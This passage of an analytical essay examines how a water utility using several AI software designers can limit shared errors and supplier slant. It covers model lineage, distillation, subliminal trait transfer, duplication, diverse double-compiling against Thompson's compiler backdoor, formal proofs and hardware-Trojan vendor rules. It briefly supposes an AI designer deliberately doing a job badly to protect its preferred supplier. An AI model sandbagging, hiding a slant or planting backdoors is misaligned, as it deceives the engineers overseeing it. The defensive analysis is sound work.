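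The utility therefore has three or four candidates at the frontier and about ten more at various distances behind it, if it also counts MiniMax, StepFun and Tencent in China and xAI, Mistral, Amazon and IBM elsewhere. A lag of a few months probably matters little for pump controls, so the utility can also consider designers behind the frontier.

Product names make the choice of designers look much wider than it is. Many coding tools add instructions, menus and file access to a model that another company trained. For example, Copilot and Cursor can both run Claude.

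Even a model's name isn't enough to establish whether it is independent of another model. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the output of its own R1 model and released them as R1-Distill-Qwen. A utility that paired one of these models with either R1 or Qwen2.5 would therefore be using two related models. Independence depends on a model's lineage, meaning the base models, data and teacher models its developer used to make it.

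### What the models have in common

Most developers start from much the same public text and code, because there is only one public web and much of the world's public code is on GitHub. Developers filter this material differently, and the leading ones don't publish what they use, so outsiders can't measure the overlap. But if most public examples of a valve controller mishandle a sensor that stops sending readings, models from several companies may well learn to do the same.

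Developers train their models on human judgments about which answers are better. They buy many of these judgments from contractors, some of whom sell to several developers. If the same workers follow similar guidelines for two competing models, both models could learn to favour the same kinds of answers. Public benchmarks also push developers towards the same targets. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on private test sets or held-out answers, which makes it harder to train for particular questions, but developers still compete on the same kinds of task. Estimates of how much any of this affects design choices are mostly guesswork.

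The evidence is better on architecture, the way a model's parts fit together. Kim and colleagues estimate that, on the Hugging Face exam questions, sharing an architecture raises the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer by 7.6 percentage points, from a base of about 40%. Coming from the same company adds 6.6 points. Some of the architecture effect may be due to shared ancestry, since many open models are modified copies of other models.

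Training methods spread quickly too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Researchers change employers, and even the richest companies read their rivals' papers.

### Distillation

Some developers train their models on the output of a competitor's model. In distillation, a developer has a strong "teacher" model answer many questions, then trains a "student" model on the answers. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

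In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies allege that these six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and describe distillation as the "critical core" of the companies' model development. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*.

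Some of the agencies' details look wrong. They say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't release those models until August and September 2025. They also say that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected that model. The accusation may still be true overall, but these problems are a reason not to rely on the list for any particular model's lineage.

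People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic had earlier alleged more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* discusses these allegations and judges DeepSeek's use too small to matter. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs by a factor of several, but not by the factor of ten that many Chinese companies would need to catch up. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is useful for starting off a model's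 reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert expects its effect to keep shrinking as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

The utility needs to know how many of the teacher's habits the student picked up, but most of this debate is about how much ability it gained. A few million answers could account for little of a student's skill and still determine which database it prefers. Lambert thinks this kind of training is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, a habit that nobody would have chosen to copy. Later training may remove many of these habits, however. No published study seems to compare the design choices a teacher and its student make when left free to choose, although the experiment would be fairly easy.

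Distillation probably gives the utility more capable designers to choose from while making them more alike. Western developers can also distill Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a Western model, Inkling, whose developer learned from Moonshot's Kimi. If Kimi did learn from Claude, some of Claude's traits could have reached Inkling through Moonshot and Inkling's developer.

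Models also learn from each other without anyone arranging it. AI agents now write a large share of new code, so a developer that trains its next model on public code also trains it on their work. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) adds that models write synthetic training data, filter training text and judge other models' answers. If two developers use the same model to decide which code is good enough to train on, both of their new models could pick up its preferences.

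### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer might try to remove a teacher's slant by deleting every mention of company A from its answers. This may not always work because of subliminal learning, an effect Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything else and train a student on the rest. The student then names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than before.

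Cloud and colleagues found that this works when the teacher and student start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student with the same starting weights can learn to reproduce those numbers by shifting its own activity in the same direction, which also gives it a liking for cats. In a different model, that direction would represent something else.

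The effect extends beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a Qwen model got much better at counting letters after learning from a more skilled copy's answers to ordinary instructions, eventually reaching 59.8% accuracy. A Nemotron student reached only 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for one whose teacher lacked the skill.

Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026) that the effect comes from one training method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose "rank" sets how many directions it can change the model in. The trait passed best at intermediate ranks and not at all when the researchers retrained the whole model. Its transfer also depended on context. A student model whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the test used the same background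 instructions as the training, but in only 13% without those instructions, compared with 9% for the original model.

Feng and colleagues replied in November that the effect isn't specific to LoRA. They adjusted the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and weakened steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully retrained one. But other ways of restricting how far training can change a model also strengthened the effect, as did adding more data, and full retraining could pass on the trait with enough data. The effect therefore seems fragile, as Nief and colleagues claimed, but not for the reason they gave.

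A shared base model isn't always necessary either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They measured the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group did. By chance, that share would rarely exceed about 6%.

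| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
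| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some of the trait still passed between unrelated models, but much less. The main risk for the utility is probably that two vendors will customise the same open-weight model using data from a teacher model in the same family.

Filtering is also difficult because related traits can transfer instead. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher model told to prefer emerald could raise a student model's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. A test for a preference for one of company A's products could therefore miss a new preference for another.

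But a slant towards company A can usually spread without a hidden channel. A teacher's code names the services it uses, so a student from any model family can learn to favour them by training on that code.

### The effective number of designers

If five designers are partly alike, how many independent ones are they worth? Suppose each of n designers estimates how large a tank should be. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two designers have correlation ρ, which makes their covariance ρσ². The variance of the average adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and divides by n²:

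Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of designers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For five designers at ρ = 0.6, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5.

| Designers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
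| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, because averaging removes only the part of the error that the designers don't share. Three designers at ρ = 0.3 are therefore worth more than any number at ρ = 0.6. If distillation gives the utility ten designers instead of three but raises their correlation from 0.3 to 0.6, the utility is worse off.

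The same formula can describe slant. Suppose each designer typically slants 10 percentage points towards or against company A. An equal mix of five independent designers would have a typical slant of about 4.5 points (10 / √5). If the designers' slants were correlated at ρ = 0.6, the mix's typical slant would still be about 8.2 points.

A correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration, though it has some support. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. But any mistake by the human rater affects both models' differences and raises the correlation, and the correlation may differ for software design. Nobody seems to have estimated ρ for design decisions.

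The formula also assumes that all the designers are equally good, that every pair is equally alike, and that the utility averages their answers. The utility can average tank sizes, but not message services. The formula doesn't apply to a majority vote, or to cases where a single dissenting designer may be enough to alert the engineers. Even if ρ is low, all the designers may share a constant slant.

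In practice, some pairs of designers will be more alike than others, which can help the utility. If four designers have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and a fifth, equally good one is unrelated to all of them, a simple average of the five is equivalent to about 2.0 independent designers, compared with 1.5 if all five were correlated at 0.6. Adding one unrelated designer can therefore help more than adding several related ones.

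### Finding or making an outsider

The utility could start by testing whether two candidates are related. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that compares a source model with a suspect model using only the suspect's ordinary replies. However, the tester needs the source model's exact probabilities for each next word, which the makers of closed models rarely provide in full, and the test assumes that the suspect's provider isn't trying to evade it. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes how to detect whether a student model learned from a teacher model whose text carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. Rewriting the teacher's text or training the student further weakens that test. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises existing methods for lacking statistical guarantees. The utility would probably need the developers' cooperation, or a contract that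 makes vendors disclose the base and teacher models they used. Even then, finding no link would rule out only a close relationship, since unrelated models can still have learned from the same web text.

Developers could train models on separate collections of text. This is expensive because each model needs its own full training run, and each model has less text to learn from. Splitting public code at random would do little to reduce slant, because both halves would use each popular tool about equally often. The collections would have to come from different places, such as the private archives of two engineering firms, and few archives are large enough to train a capable model alone.

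A designer could also work without a language model. Some software searches for a design that satisfies a formal specification, or assembles one from approved parts. Such a designer wouldn't learn patterns from the web, but it could handle only a narrow range of jobs, and the engineers would have to write a much more exact specification. Whoever chose the approved parts would also have already made many of the free choices.

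Governments could pay for public or national models. A public model can have open training data, which lets auditors trace its lineage, but public ownership doesn't make it independent. Epoch AI notes that the process used to make Olmo 3, a model with openly published training data, included distillation. A government that ruled out distillation would give up one of the cheaper ways to catch up with leading companies, which will soon have data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each. The government might also introduce its own slant towards domestic suppliers.

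Human engineers are the most obvious outsiders, as Almeida and colleagues' mixed pairs suggest, but they are slow and expensive, so the utility probably couldn't afford a human-designed version of each of the 200 changes. It could keep a small team that works without AI on the few early decisions that shape the rest, such as the choice of message service in change 12.

Another option is to make distillation harder. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. This might make some designers less closely related, but it could also leave the utility with fewer capable ones. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get altered designs.

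One objection to all these options is that a model different enough to be independent may be a worse designer. Good designers may be alike partly because they have learned the same correct things, and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors. But the effective-number model suggests that an unrelated designer can be much worse than the first and still be useful. Adding an equally good designer with a correlation of 0.6 cuts the error variance by 20%. In a simple average, adding an unrelated designer gives the same reduction if its error variance is 2.2 times the first designer's, which makes its typical error about 50% larger. If the utility knows how reliable each designer is and weights them accordingly, the unrelated designer's typical error can be twice the first's for the same reduction. In a simple average, though, adding an unrelated designer with more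 than three times the first's error variance makes the result worse than using the first alone.

An AI designer may be even less capable and still be useful if the aim is to expose slant, because any alternative design that meets the acceptance criteria can show that the criteria left a choice open, even if the utility never builds it.

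## Giving the same design task to several designers

Under duplication, two AI designers would each write change 12, which carries messages between pumping stations, without seeing each other's work. The water utility has to compare the two versions to learn anything from the second designer.

### Three uses for a second design

Both designers need the same specification, acceptance criteria and interfaces (the form in which readings arrive and commands leave) so that the engineers can compare the results. But comparison won't expose a mistake in any of these shared parts.

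The utility could then use the second design in three ways.

| Use | What gets compared | Who or what settles a difference | What the utility runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting at run time | Outputs, on every input | A voting program, at once | All the designs |
| Testing before release | Outputs, on a large set of test inputs | An engineer, who works out which design is wrong | One corrected design |
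| Choosing | The designs themselves, including the products they depend on | An engineer or manager | One design |

Voting protects the system while it runs, but the utility has to maintain every version. Testing the designs against each other is cheaper, and the engineers don't need to know the right answers in advance. Researchers have found hundreds of bugs in C compilers by giving several compilers the same random programs and comparing the results.

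This kind of test is most useful for errors that don't cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, which break unwritten rules about how software should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The company tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. An AI reviewer may therefore sometimes be a cheaper alternative to a second design.

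When the utility chooses between designs, the result depends heavily on who makes the choice. In the earlier example, two designers with the same slant both picked company A in 49 of 100 changes and differed in 42. A judge who always sides with A would raise its total to 91, while one who always sides with its rival B would leave it at 49. Either designer alone would have given A 70 changes, so a slanted judge can make using two designers worse than using one. An AI judge from the same company as one of the designers would be an especially poor choice.

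### A calculation, a supplier and a file format

Two designs can differ where more than one option is acceptable, so a difference alone doesn't prove a mistake. How much this matters depends on the kind of decision.

Suppose one of the utility's changes calculates how much water is in a tank from the water's depth. The tank is a cylinder lying on its side and holds 100,000 litres. The first designer assumes volume rises in proportion to depth. That gives the right answer when the tank is empty, half full or full, and the acceptance criteria test only those levels. At a quarter of the full depth, the program reports 25,000 litres when the tank holds about 19,600. A second designer who uses the right formula will get a different answer at almost every other level, and anyone comparing the two can use geometry to determine which is correct.

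Duplication works well here, though the engineers have to ignore small rounding differences. It fails if both designers make the same mistake, which is more likely if the specification doesn't mention that the tank lies on its side.

Change 12 is harder to assess. Suppose the first design uses company A's message service, and the second uses a free program on the utility's own computers. Both deliver every message, so their outputs don't differ. The engineers have to compare the designs directly, starting with a list of the outside products each one needs. They will learn that a design can meet the criteria without company A, but not that choosing A was a mistake, since A may offer round-the-clock support, which the criteria don't mention.

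If both designs use A, the engineers learn even less. A may be the only service that works, or the best one, or both designers may just choose it out of habit. One way to find out is to force diversity by asking for a design that doesn't use A. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) shows that forcing diversity limits the worst-case effects on reliability when nobody knows in advance how reliable each method will be.

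Forcing a design without A can also work against slant even when every available designer prefers A. If that design passes and takes two extra days, the dependence on A was a convenience, but if it takes six extra months, there was probably a good reason for it. The first designer could write this version itself if its preference is only a habit, but a designer that prefers A to serve some aim might do the job badly on purpose.

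Two designers could produce different designs for Change 58, which stores old sensor readings, without either being better. One might use plain text tables, which almost any program can open, and another a compressed format that takes up less space. The two archives would differ in almost every byte. The engineers could check that both return the same readings, but that would confirm only that both designs work. A vote among three designers would favour whichever format is most popular with them.

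### Thompson's compiler

The strongest example of a second design exposing hidden influence involves sabotage that nobody could find by reading the source code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how to hide a change in a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into an executable that a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they use each version to compile the next.

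Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained the trick in three stages. The first was a program that prints its own source code, along with any other material the programmer adds.

The second stage showed that a compiler can pass on information that is no longer in its source. Suppose programmers want the C compiler to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, which has character code 11. They first write 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The new compiler recognises the symbol, so they can replace the number in the source with the symbol. From then on, the number is only in the executable, which passes it on each time someone uses it to compile a new version.

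In the third stage, Thompson made the compiler recognise the Unix program that checks passwords and add code to it that accepted an extra password he knew. A second change made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new executable. Thompson could then delete both changes from the compiler's source. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the corrupted executable would produce another corrupted compiler.

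### Compiling twice

In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested using a second compiler to detect the "trusting trust" attack. Wheeler (2009) developed the idea into a full method in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* and proved that it works under stated assumptions.

In the simplest case, the suspect compiler A is supposed to have come from compiling its own source code, s, with an earlier compiler built from the same source. The defender also needs a trusted compiler, T, which can compile s. The steps are:

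1. Compile s with A and check that the result is identical to A. A corrupted compiler can pass this check, but a failure suggests that the defender doesn't have the exact source or settings.
2. Compile s with T. Call the result stage 1.
3. Compile s again, this time with stage 1. Call the result stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with A, bit by bit.

If c(s, X) means the result of compiling s with compiler X, then:

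stage 2 = c(s, c(s, T))

Stage 1 will probably look nothing like A, because T translates the same source into different machine instructions. But stage 1 and an untampered A should both behave as s specifies, so they should produce the same output from the same source. Stage 2 should therefore be identical to an untampered A. If A contains Thompson's changes, stage 2 won't match it, because T had no such changes to pass on.

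The method makes three main assumptions. First, T and the other tools must contain nothing hidden that affects this job, although T may be slow or even malicious in other ways. Second, T must interpret the programming language as s requires. Third, the compiler that s describes must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. Timestamps in the output can break this assumption, and so can uninitialised memory, as Wheeler found in a small C compiler. A mismatch therefore shows that something is wrong, but not necessarily that someone tampered with A.

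Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and it detected the corruption.

Knight and Leveson found that separate programs share failures, but this does little to weaken this method. Wheeler points out that they tested programs on a million inputs, whereas here the only input that matters is the compiler's source code. Two compilers may share ordinary bugs, but they are very unlikely to contain the same self-copying change by accident. The defender can also choose T after the attack, so an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might choose.

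T still has to be different enough from A and its tools. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a test of GNU Mes, a small C compiler for building an operating system from source. The testers used three Linux-based systems with three major versions of GCC and got bit-for-bit identical results. Wheeler thinks this adds only limited confidence, because all three tests used GCC and many of the same components.

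### Why designs seldom match exactly

Diverse double-compiling works because the second compilation removes the effects of T's free choices. The many choices T makes when it translates s into stage 1 affect stage 1's arrangement and speed, but not its output, which depends only on the source code if the assumptions hold.

Thousands of sound designs could meet the utility's specification for carrying messages between pumping stations, and no second step would turn two honest designers' different solutions into the same one. Even when two designs should be identical, checking that they are may be difficult. Wheeler notes that testing whether two computer chips are equal is fundamentally harder than testing whether two pieces of software are.

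A successful test also shows only that the compiler's executable matches its source. In 2016 people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding calls to a data-reporting service to the programs it compiled. Wheeler says diverse double-compiling would not typically detect such additions. It would also miss a preference for company A written openly into the source. The utility could still use the test to check the compiler that turns approved source code into running pump controls.

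Exact comparison is also possible for some small pieces of software. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) had language models write variants of 30 functions from real C programs, then used an automated checker to prove that 234 of the variants always gave the same output as the original functions. Running these variants side by side can reveal errors introduced by a faulty compiler. Each original function served as a complete specification, so any difference in output had to be an error.

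### Proof instead of a second designer

If engineers can state exactly what a program must do, they may not need a second designer to catch errors. They can instead require a machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies every logical step showing that the program has a stated property. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, so the engineers don't have to worry about whether two AI models learned from the same data.

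Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which give a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The project converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof and found hundreds of bugs, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

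The proofs cover 239 entry points, where a fuzz test passes data to a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of checks written into the code. They apply to inputs under 64 MB and to a model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for more common hardware. It covers a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor found in most servers. Both projects examined the compiled program instead of its source, so their results don't depend on a trustworthy compiler. An attempt to prove that the Unix login program accepts only the right passwords could therefore expose Thompson's change, if someone thought to make one.

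A proof that the utility's tank calculation never crashes wouldn't rule out its error of reporting 25,000 litres instead of 19,600. To rule that out, the engineers would have to state the right formula. This can be done for larger programs too. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows its published specification. But even that specification leaves some choices open, since two programs can compress the same file differently and both follow it.

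Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the harder part. Their employer sells verification services, so it has an interest in this view, but others share it. Wayne (2026) warns in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that some properties can't be expressed at all in TLA+, a popular language for specifying and checking designs.

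The engineers could try to prove that the pumps would keep running if company A's service disappeared. The proof would fail for a design that relied too heavily on A. But someone would have to think of that requirement, and the proof would not cover other suppliers. A slant is harder to specify because it shows up only across many programs, each of which may be correct.

Keles, who is very optimistic about formal verification, says in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things and that verified systems can still have bugs. A utility buying such software should therefore ask which properties the proof covers. But if proofs do catch most errors, the utility could use its second designer mainly to find alternative designs.

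### Taking the choice away from the designers

The utility could narrow the specification to require plain text tables with a fixed layout. Neither designer could then favour another format, and the engineers could compare the two archives exactly.

But whoever writes the specification now makes the choice. If the engineers ask an AI assistant for help writing it, the assistant's slant could affect every designer. A narrow specification also rules out better ideas that the engineers haven't considered. Time may be less of a problem, since settling all 600 choices at half an hour each would take 300 hours, which is manageable over two years.

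A bigger problem is that the engineers can't list all the choices before they have seen a design. Once the duplicate designs have revealed some of them, the engineers could decide the few that would be hard to reverse and leave the rest to the designers.

The utility can also choose at random among acceptable designs. No designer can then be sure that its preference will win, but random choice doesn't remove a slant that the designers share, however many designs the utility collects.

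It works better to list the different options that appear in the designs and choose among those, giving each option the same chance. Suppose there are two options, A and B, and n designers who each independently pick A 70% of the time. The probability of ending up with A is then:

P(A) = 0.7ⁿ + ½(1 − 0.7ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ)

The first term is the probability that every design uses A, which leaves no other option to choose. The second is half the probability that both options appear.

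| Number of designs | A's share under majority vote | A's share if the utility picks a random design | A's share if the utility picks a random option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% | 66% |
| 5 | 84% | 70% | 58% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% | 52% |

Nine designs nearly eliminate the slant in this example, but that is a lot of designs for one decision. If the designers tend to make the same choices, even nine may not be enough. When all of them pick A every time, there is no second option to draw. The engineers could use fewer resources by adding a known alternative to the list themselves and asking one designer to build whichever option wins.

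The engineers also have to decide what counts as a separate option. If they list three of company A's products separately and only one of company B's, A has a 75% chance of winning.

A random choice also ignores quality. Two designs can both pass the acceptance criteria even though one is cheaper, faster or easier to repair, and an engineer who can see the difference should take it into account. This drawback is small for variants like those in *Galápagos*, which always give the same output, but choosing among them would not reduce dependence on one supplier.

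Drawing separately for each of 200 changes could leave the utility with several message services and archive formats to maintain. The utility could instead draw once for each major decision and make later changes follow the result. That would still limit the designer's influence, because the designer couldn't control the draw. But if company A won an early draw, the utility could end up just as dependent on A as if the designer had chosen it.

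## Dividing one system among several designers

Partitioning gives each part of a system to a different designer. At the water utility, one AI designer might build the pump controls, another the alarms and a third the archives. This limits how much of the system any one designer's slant can affect. It also costs much less than duplication, because nobody pays for the same design twice. But it does little to catch errors, because a mistake in the pump controls is about as likely as before and the engineers have no second design to compare.

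### Power moves to the integrator

When a utility has three AI designers build separate parts of a system, such as alarms and archives, someone still has to set the boundaries between the parts, write the interfaces and join the finished work. This integrator can shape the whole system. For example, if the interface requires every reading to travel through company A's message service, all three designers have to build for that service, regardless of what they would have chosen. If a fourth AI is the integrator, the utility has mostly moved the influence to that AI.

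Chip designers have long built systems from components whose suppliers they don't trust, and their methods depend heavily on a trustworthy integrator. Sengupta, Bhadauria and Mohanty (2017), in *Low Cost Security Aware High Level Synthesis Methodology*, explicitly assume that the integrator is honest and doesn't collude with any supplier, though they also cite an earlier study of an attack in which the integrator and a supplier collude. The assumption is fairly reasonable for a company integrating its own chip. The utility could come close to meeting it by having its own engineers draw the boundaries and write the interfaces. That involves far fewer decisions than the 600 free choices in its 200 changes.

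Some AI tools already divide work among models, though usually to save money. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that assigns each chip-design task to a model based on how hard the task looks, which cuts the cost of using the models by 40%. GitHub's system for choosing a model at each step of a Copilot task works similarly. A company that runs such a system and also makes one of the models could send the most influential parts of the work to its own model.

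### Three designers, each with a 10% chance of slant

Suppose that each of three designers has a 10% chance of a harmful slant, and that all harmful slants lean the same way. If one designer builds everything, the whole system is slanted 10% of the time. If each designer builds one part and their slants are independent, then:

P(some part is slanted) = 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

P(every part is slanted) = 0.1³ = 0.1%

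With duplication, all three design the whole system and the utility takes the majority choice. The result is slanted if at least two of the designers are:

P(the majority is slanted) = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If the designers fully share their slants, so that either all three have one or none does, every figure returns to 10%. The table also includes the correlation of 0.6 used earlier as an illustration, which here means that the designers fully share their slants 60% of the time and are independent otherwise.

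| Outcome | Independent slants | Correlation of 0.6 | Fully shared slants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One designer: whole system slanted | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Partitioning: some part slanted | 27.1% | 16.8% | 10% |
| Partitioning: every part slanted | 0.1% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Duplication: majority slanted | 2.8% | 7.1% | 10% |

Partitioning doesn't reduce the average amount of slant, which is 10% of the system in every column if the parts are equal in size. If the slants are independent, partitioning makes a completely slanted system very rare but a partly slanted one much more common. A correlation of 0.6 makes a completely slanted system 60 times more likely than it would be with independent slants, which removes much of the benefit.

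Duplication looks better on these numbers, but it takes three times as much design work. The 2.8% also depends on the two even-handed designers agreeing with each other. When there are several good options, they may each pick a different one, leaving no majority.

### When one slanted part is enough

A partial slant is tolerable if the harm grows with the share of the system affected. Dependence on a supplier mostly works this way. If company A runs only the archives and doubles its prices, the utility can rebuild the archives without changing the pumps. If real harm requires at least two of the three parts to be slanted, its probability under partitioning is also 2.8%, and partitioning requires a third of the design work that duplication does.

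In other cases one part can do all the damage. The login program determines who may control the pumps, and the program that installs updates can replace any other part. A part that leaks passwords is enough to expose the system. For harms like these, the relevant figure is the 27.1% chance that at least one part is slanted, and adding designers raises it. With ten designers and ten parts, it is 65%.

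An early choice can also spread from one part to the next without any sabotage, as it did when Catal and colleagues gave models a ready-made first file. If the designer of the utility's message service picks company A, the designers of the alarms and archives may well pick it too. The utility could reduce this spread by having the designers work at the same time from a neutral interface.

### How chip designers assign work to vendors

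A modern chip contains many ready-made blocks of circuitry from outside vendors. A vendor could hide a hardware Trojan, which is malicious circuitry that stays dormant until something triggers it, in one of these blocks. Sengupta and colleagues give the example of an adder that passes its tests and later starts subtracting.

A chip can check for errors by doing every calculation on two blocks and comparing the answers. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (Karri, 2019) explains that this catches random faults but can miss a Trojan if both blocks come from the same vendor, because they will give the same wrong answer. Duplicated operations should therefore go to different vendors. *High-level synthesis for run-time hardware Trojan detection and recovery* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2014) uses vendor diversity to help a working chip detect a Trojan and recover from it. The paper also points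 out that buyers have no trusted copy of an outside vendor's block to test against.

Blocks from one vendor can also work together. In Karri's example, a security camera's chip contains a timer and a bus controller, which manages the chip's internal connections, from the same malicious vendor. The timer hides a signal in an ordinary message, the bus controller cuts the connections, and the picture in the control room freezes while an intruder walks in. To prevent this, connected operations should also go to different vendors, as should any two operations that feed the same third one. In one of Karri's test designs, which has 391 operations, these rules apply to 670 directly connected pairs and 536 pairs that feed the same operation.

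Rajendran, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *High-level synthesis for security and trust*, set out rules of this kind, and Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, in *Building trustworthy systems using untrusted components*, developed them further. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Energy-Efficient MPSoC with Untrustworthy 3PIP Cores*, apply two rules to chips with several processor cores. If v(i) is the vendor whose core runs task i, and i′ is the duplicate of that task, the rules amount to:

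v(i) ≠ v(i′) for every task i

v(i) ≠ v(j) whenever task i passes data to task j on another core

Finding the smallest number of vendors is then like colouring a map, where each colour stands for one vendor and cores that must have different vendors get different colours. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, 11 tasks and their duplicates run on five cores, which need three vendors.

The utility could also use the rule about connected parts. Its message service exchanges data with the pumps, alarms and archives, so the service's designer couldn't build any of those. If the other three never exchange data directly, the rule would allow one designer to build all of them. This division would prevent secret signals between parts but leave one designer with most of the system. Limiting a slant would therefore require another rule about how much any one designer may build.

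The method in *Shielding Heterogeneous MPSoCs From Untrustworthy 3PIPs Through Security-Driven Task Scheduling* (Liu, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) satisfied its rules with at most four vendors and no extra cores. The chip's work took 81% longer, which is reasonable for a method that runs every task twice. Sun and colleagues later cut energy use to about a third of what existing solutions needed, without lengthening the schedule. Sengupta and colleagues reduced a combined measure of chip area and delay by 82.4% compared with an earlier secure method. Both savings are relative to other protected designs, so they don't show how much energy, area or delay protection adds to an unprotected design.

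Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) found in *Security-Driven Task Scheduling for Multiprocessor System-on-Chips with Performance Constraints* that secret communication was still possible under the existing rules, and they added another rule.

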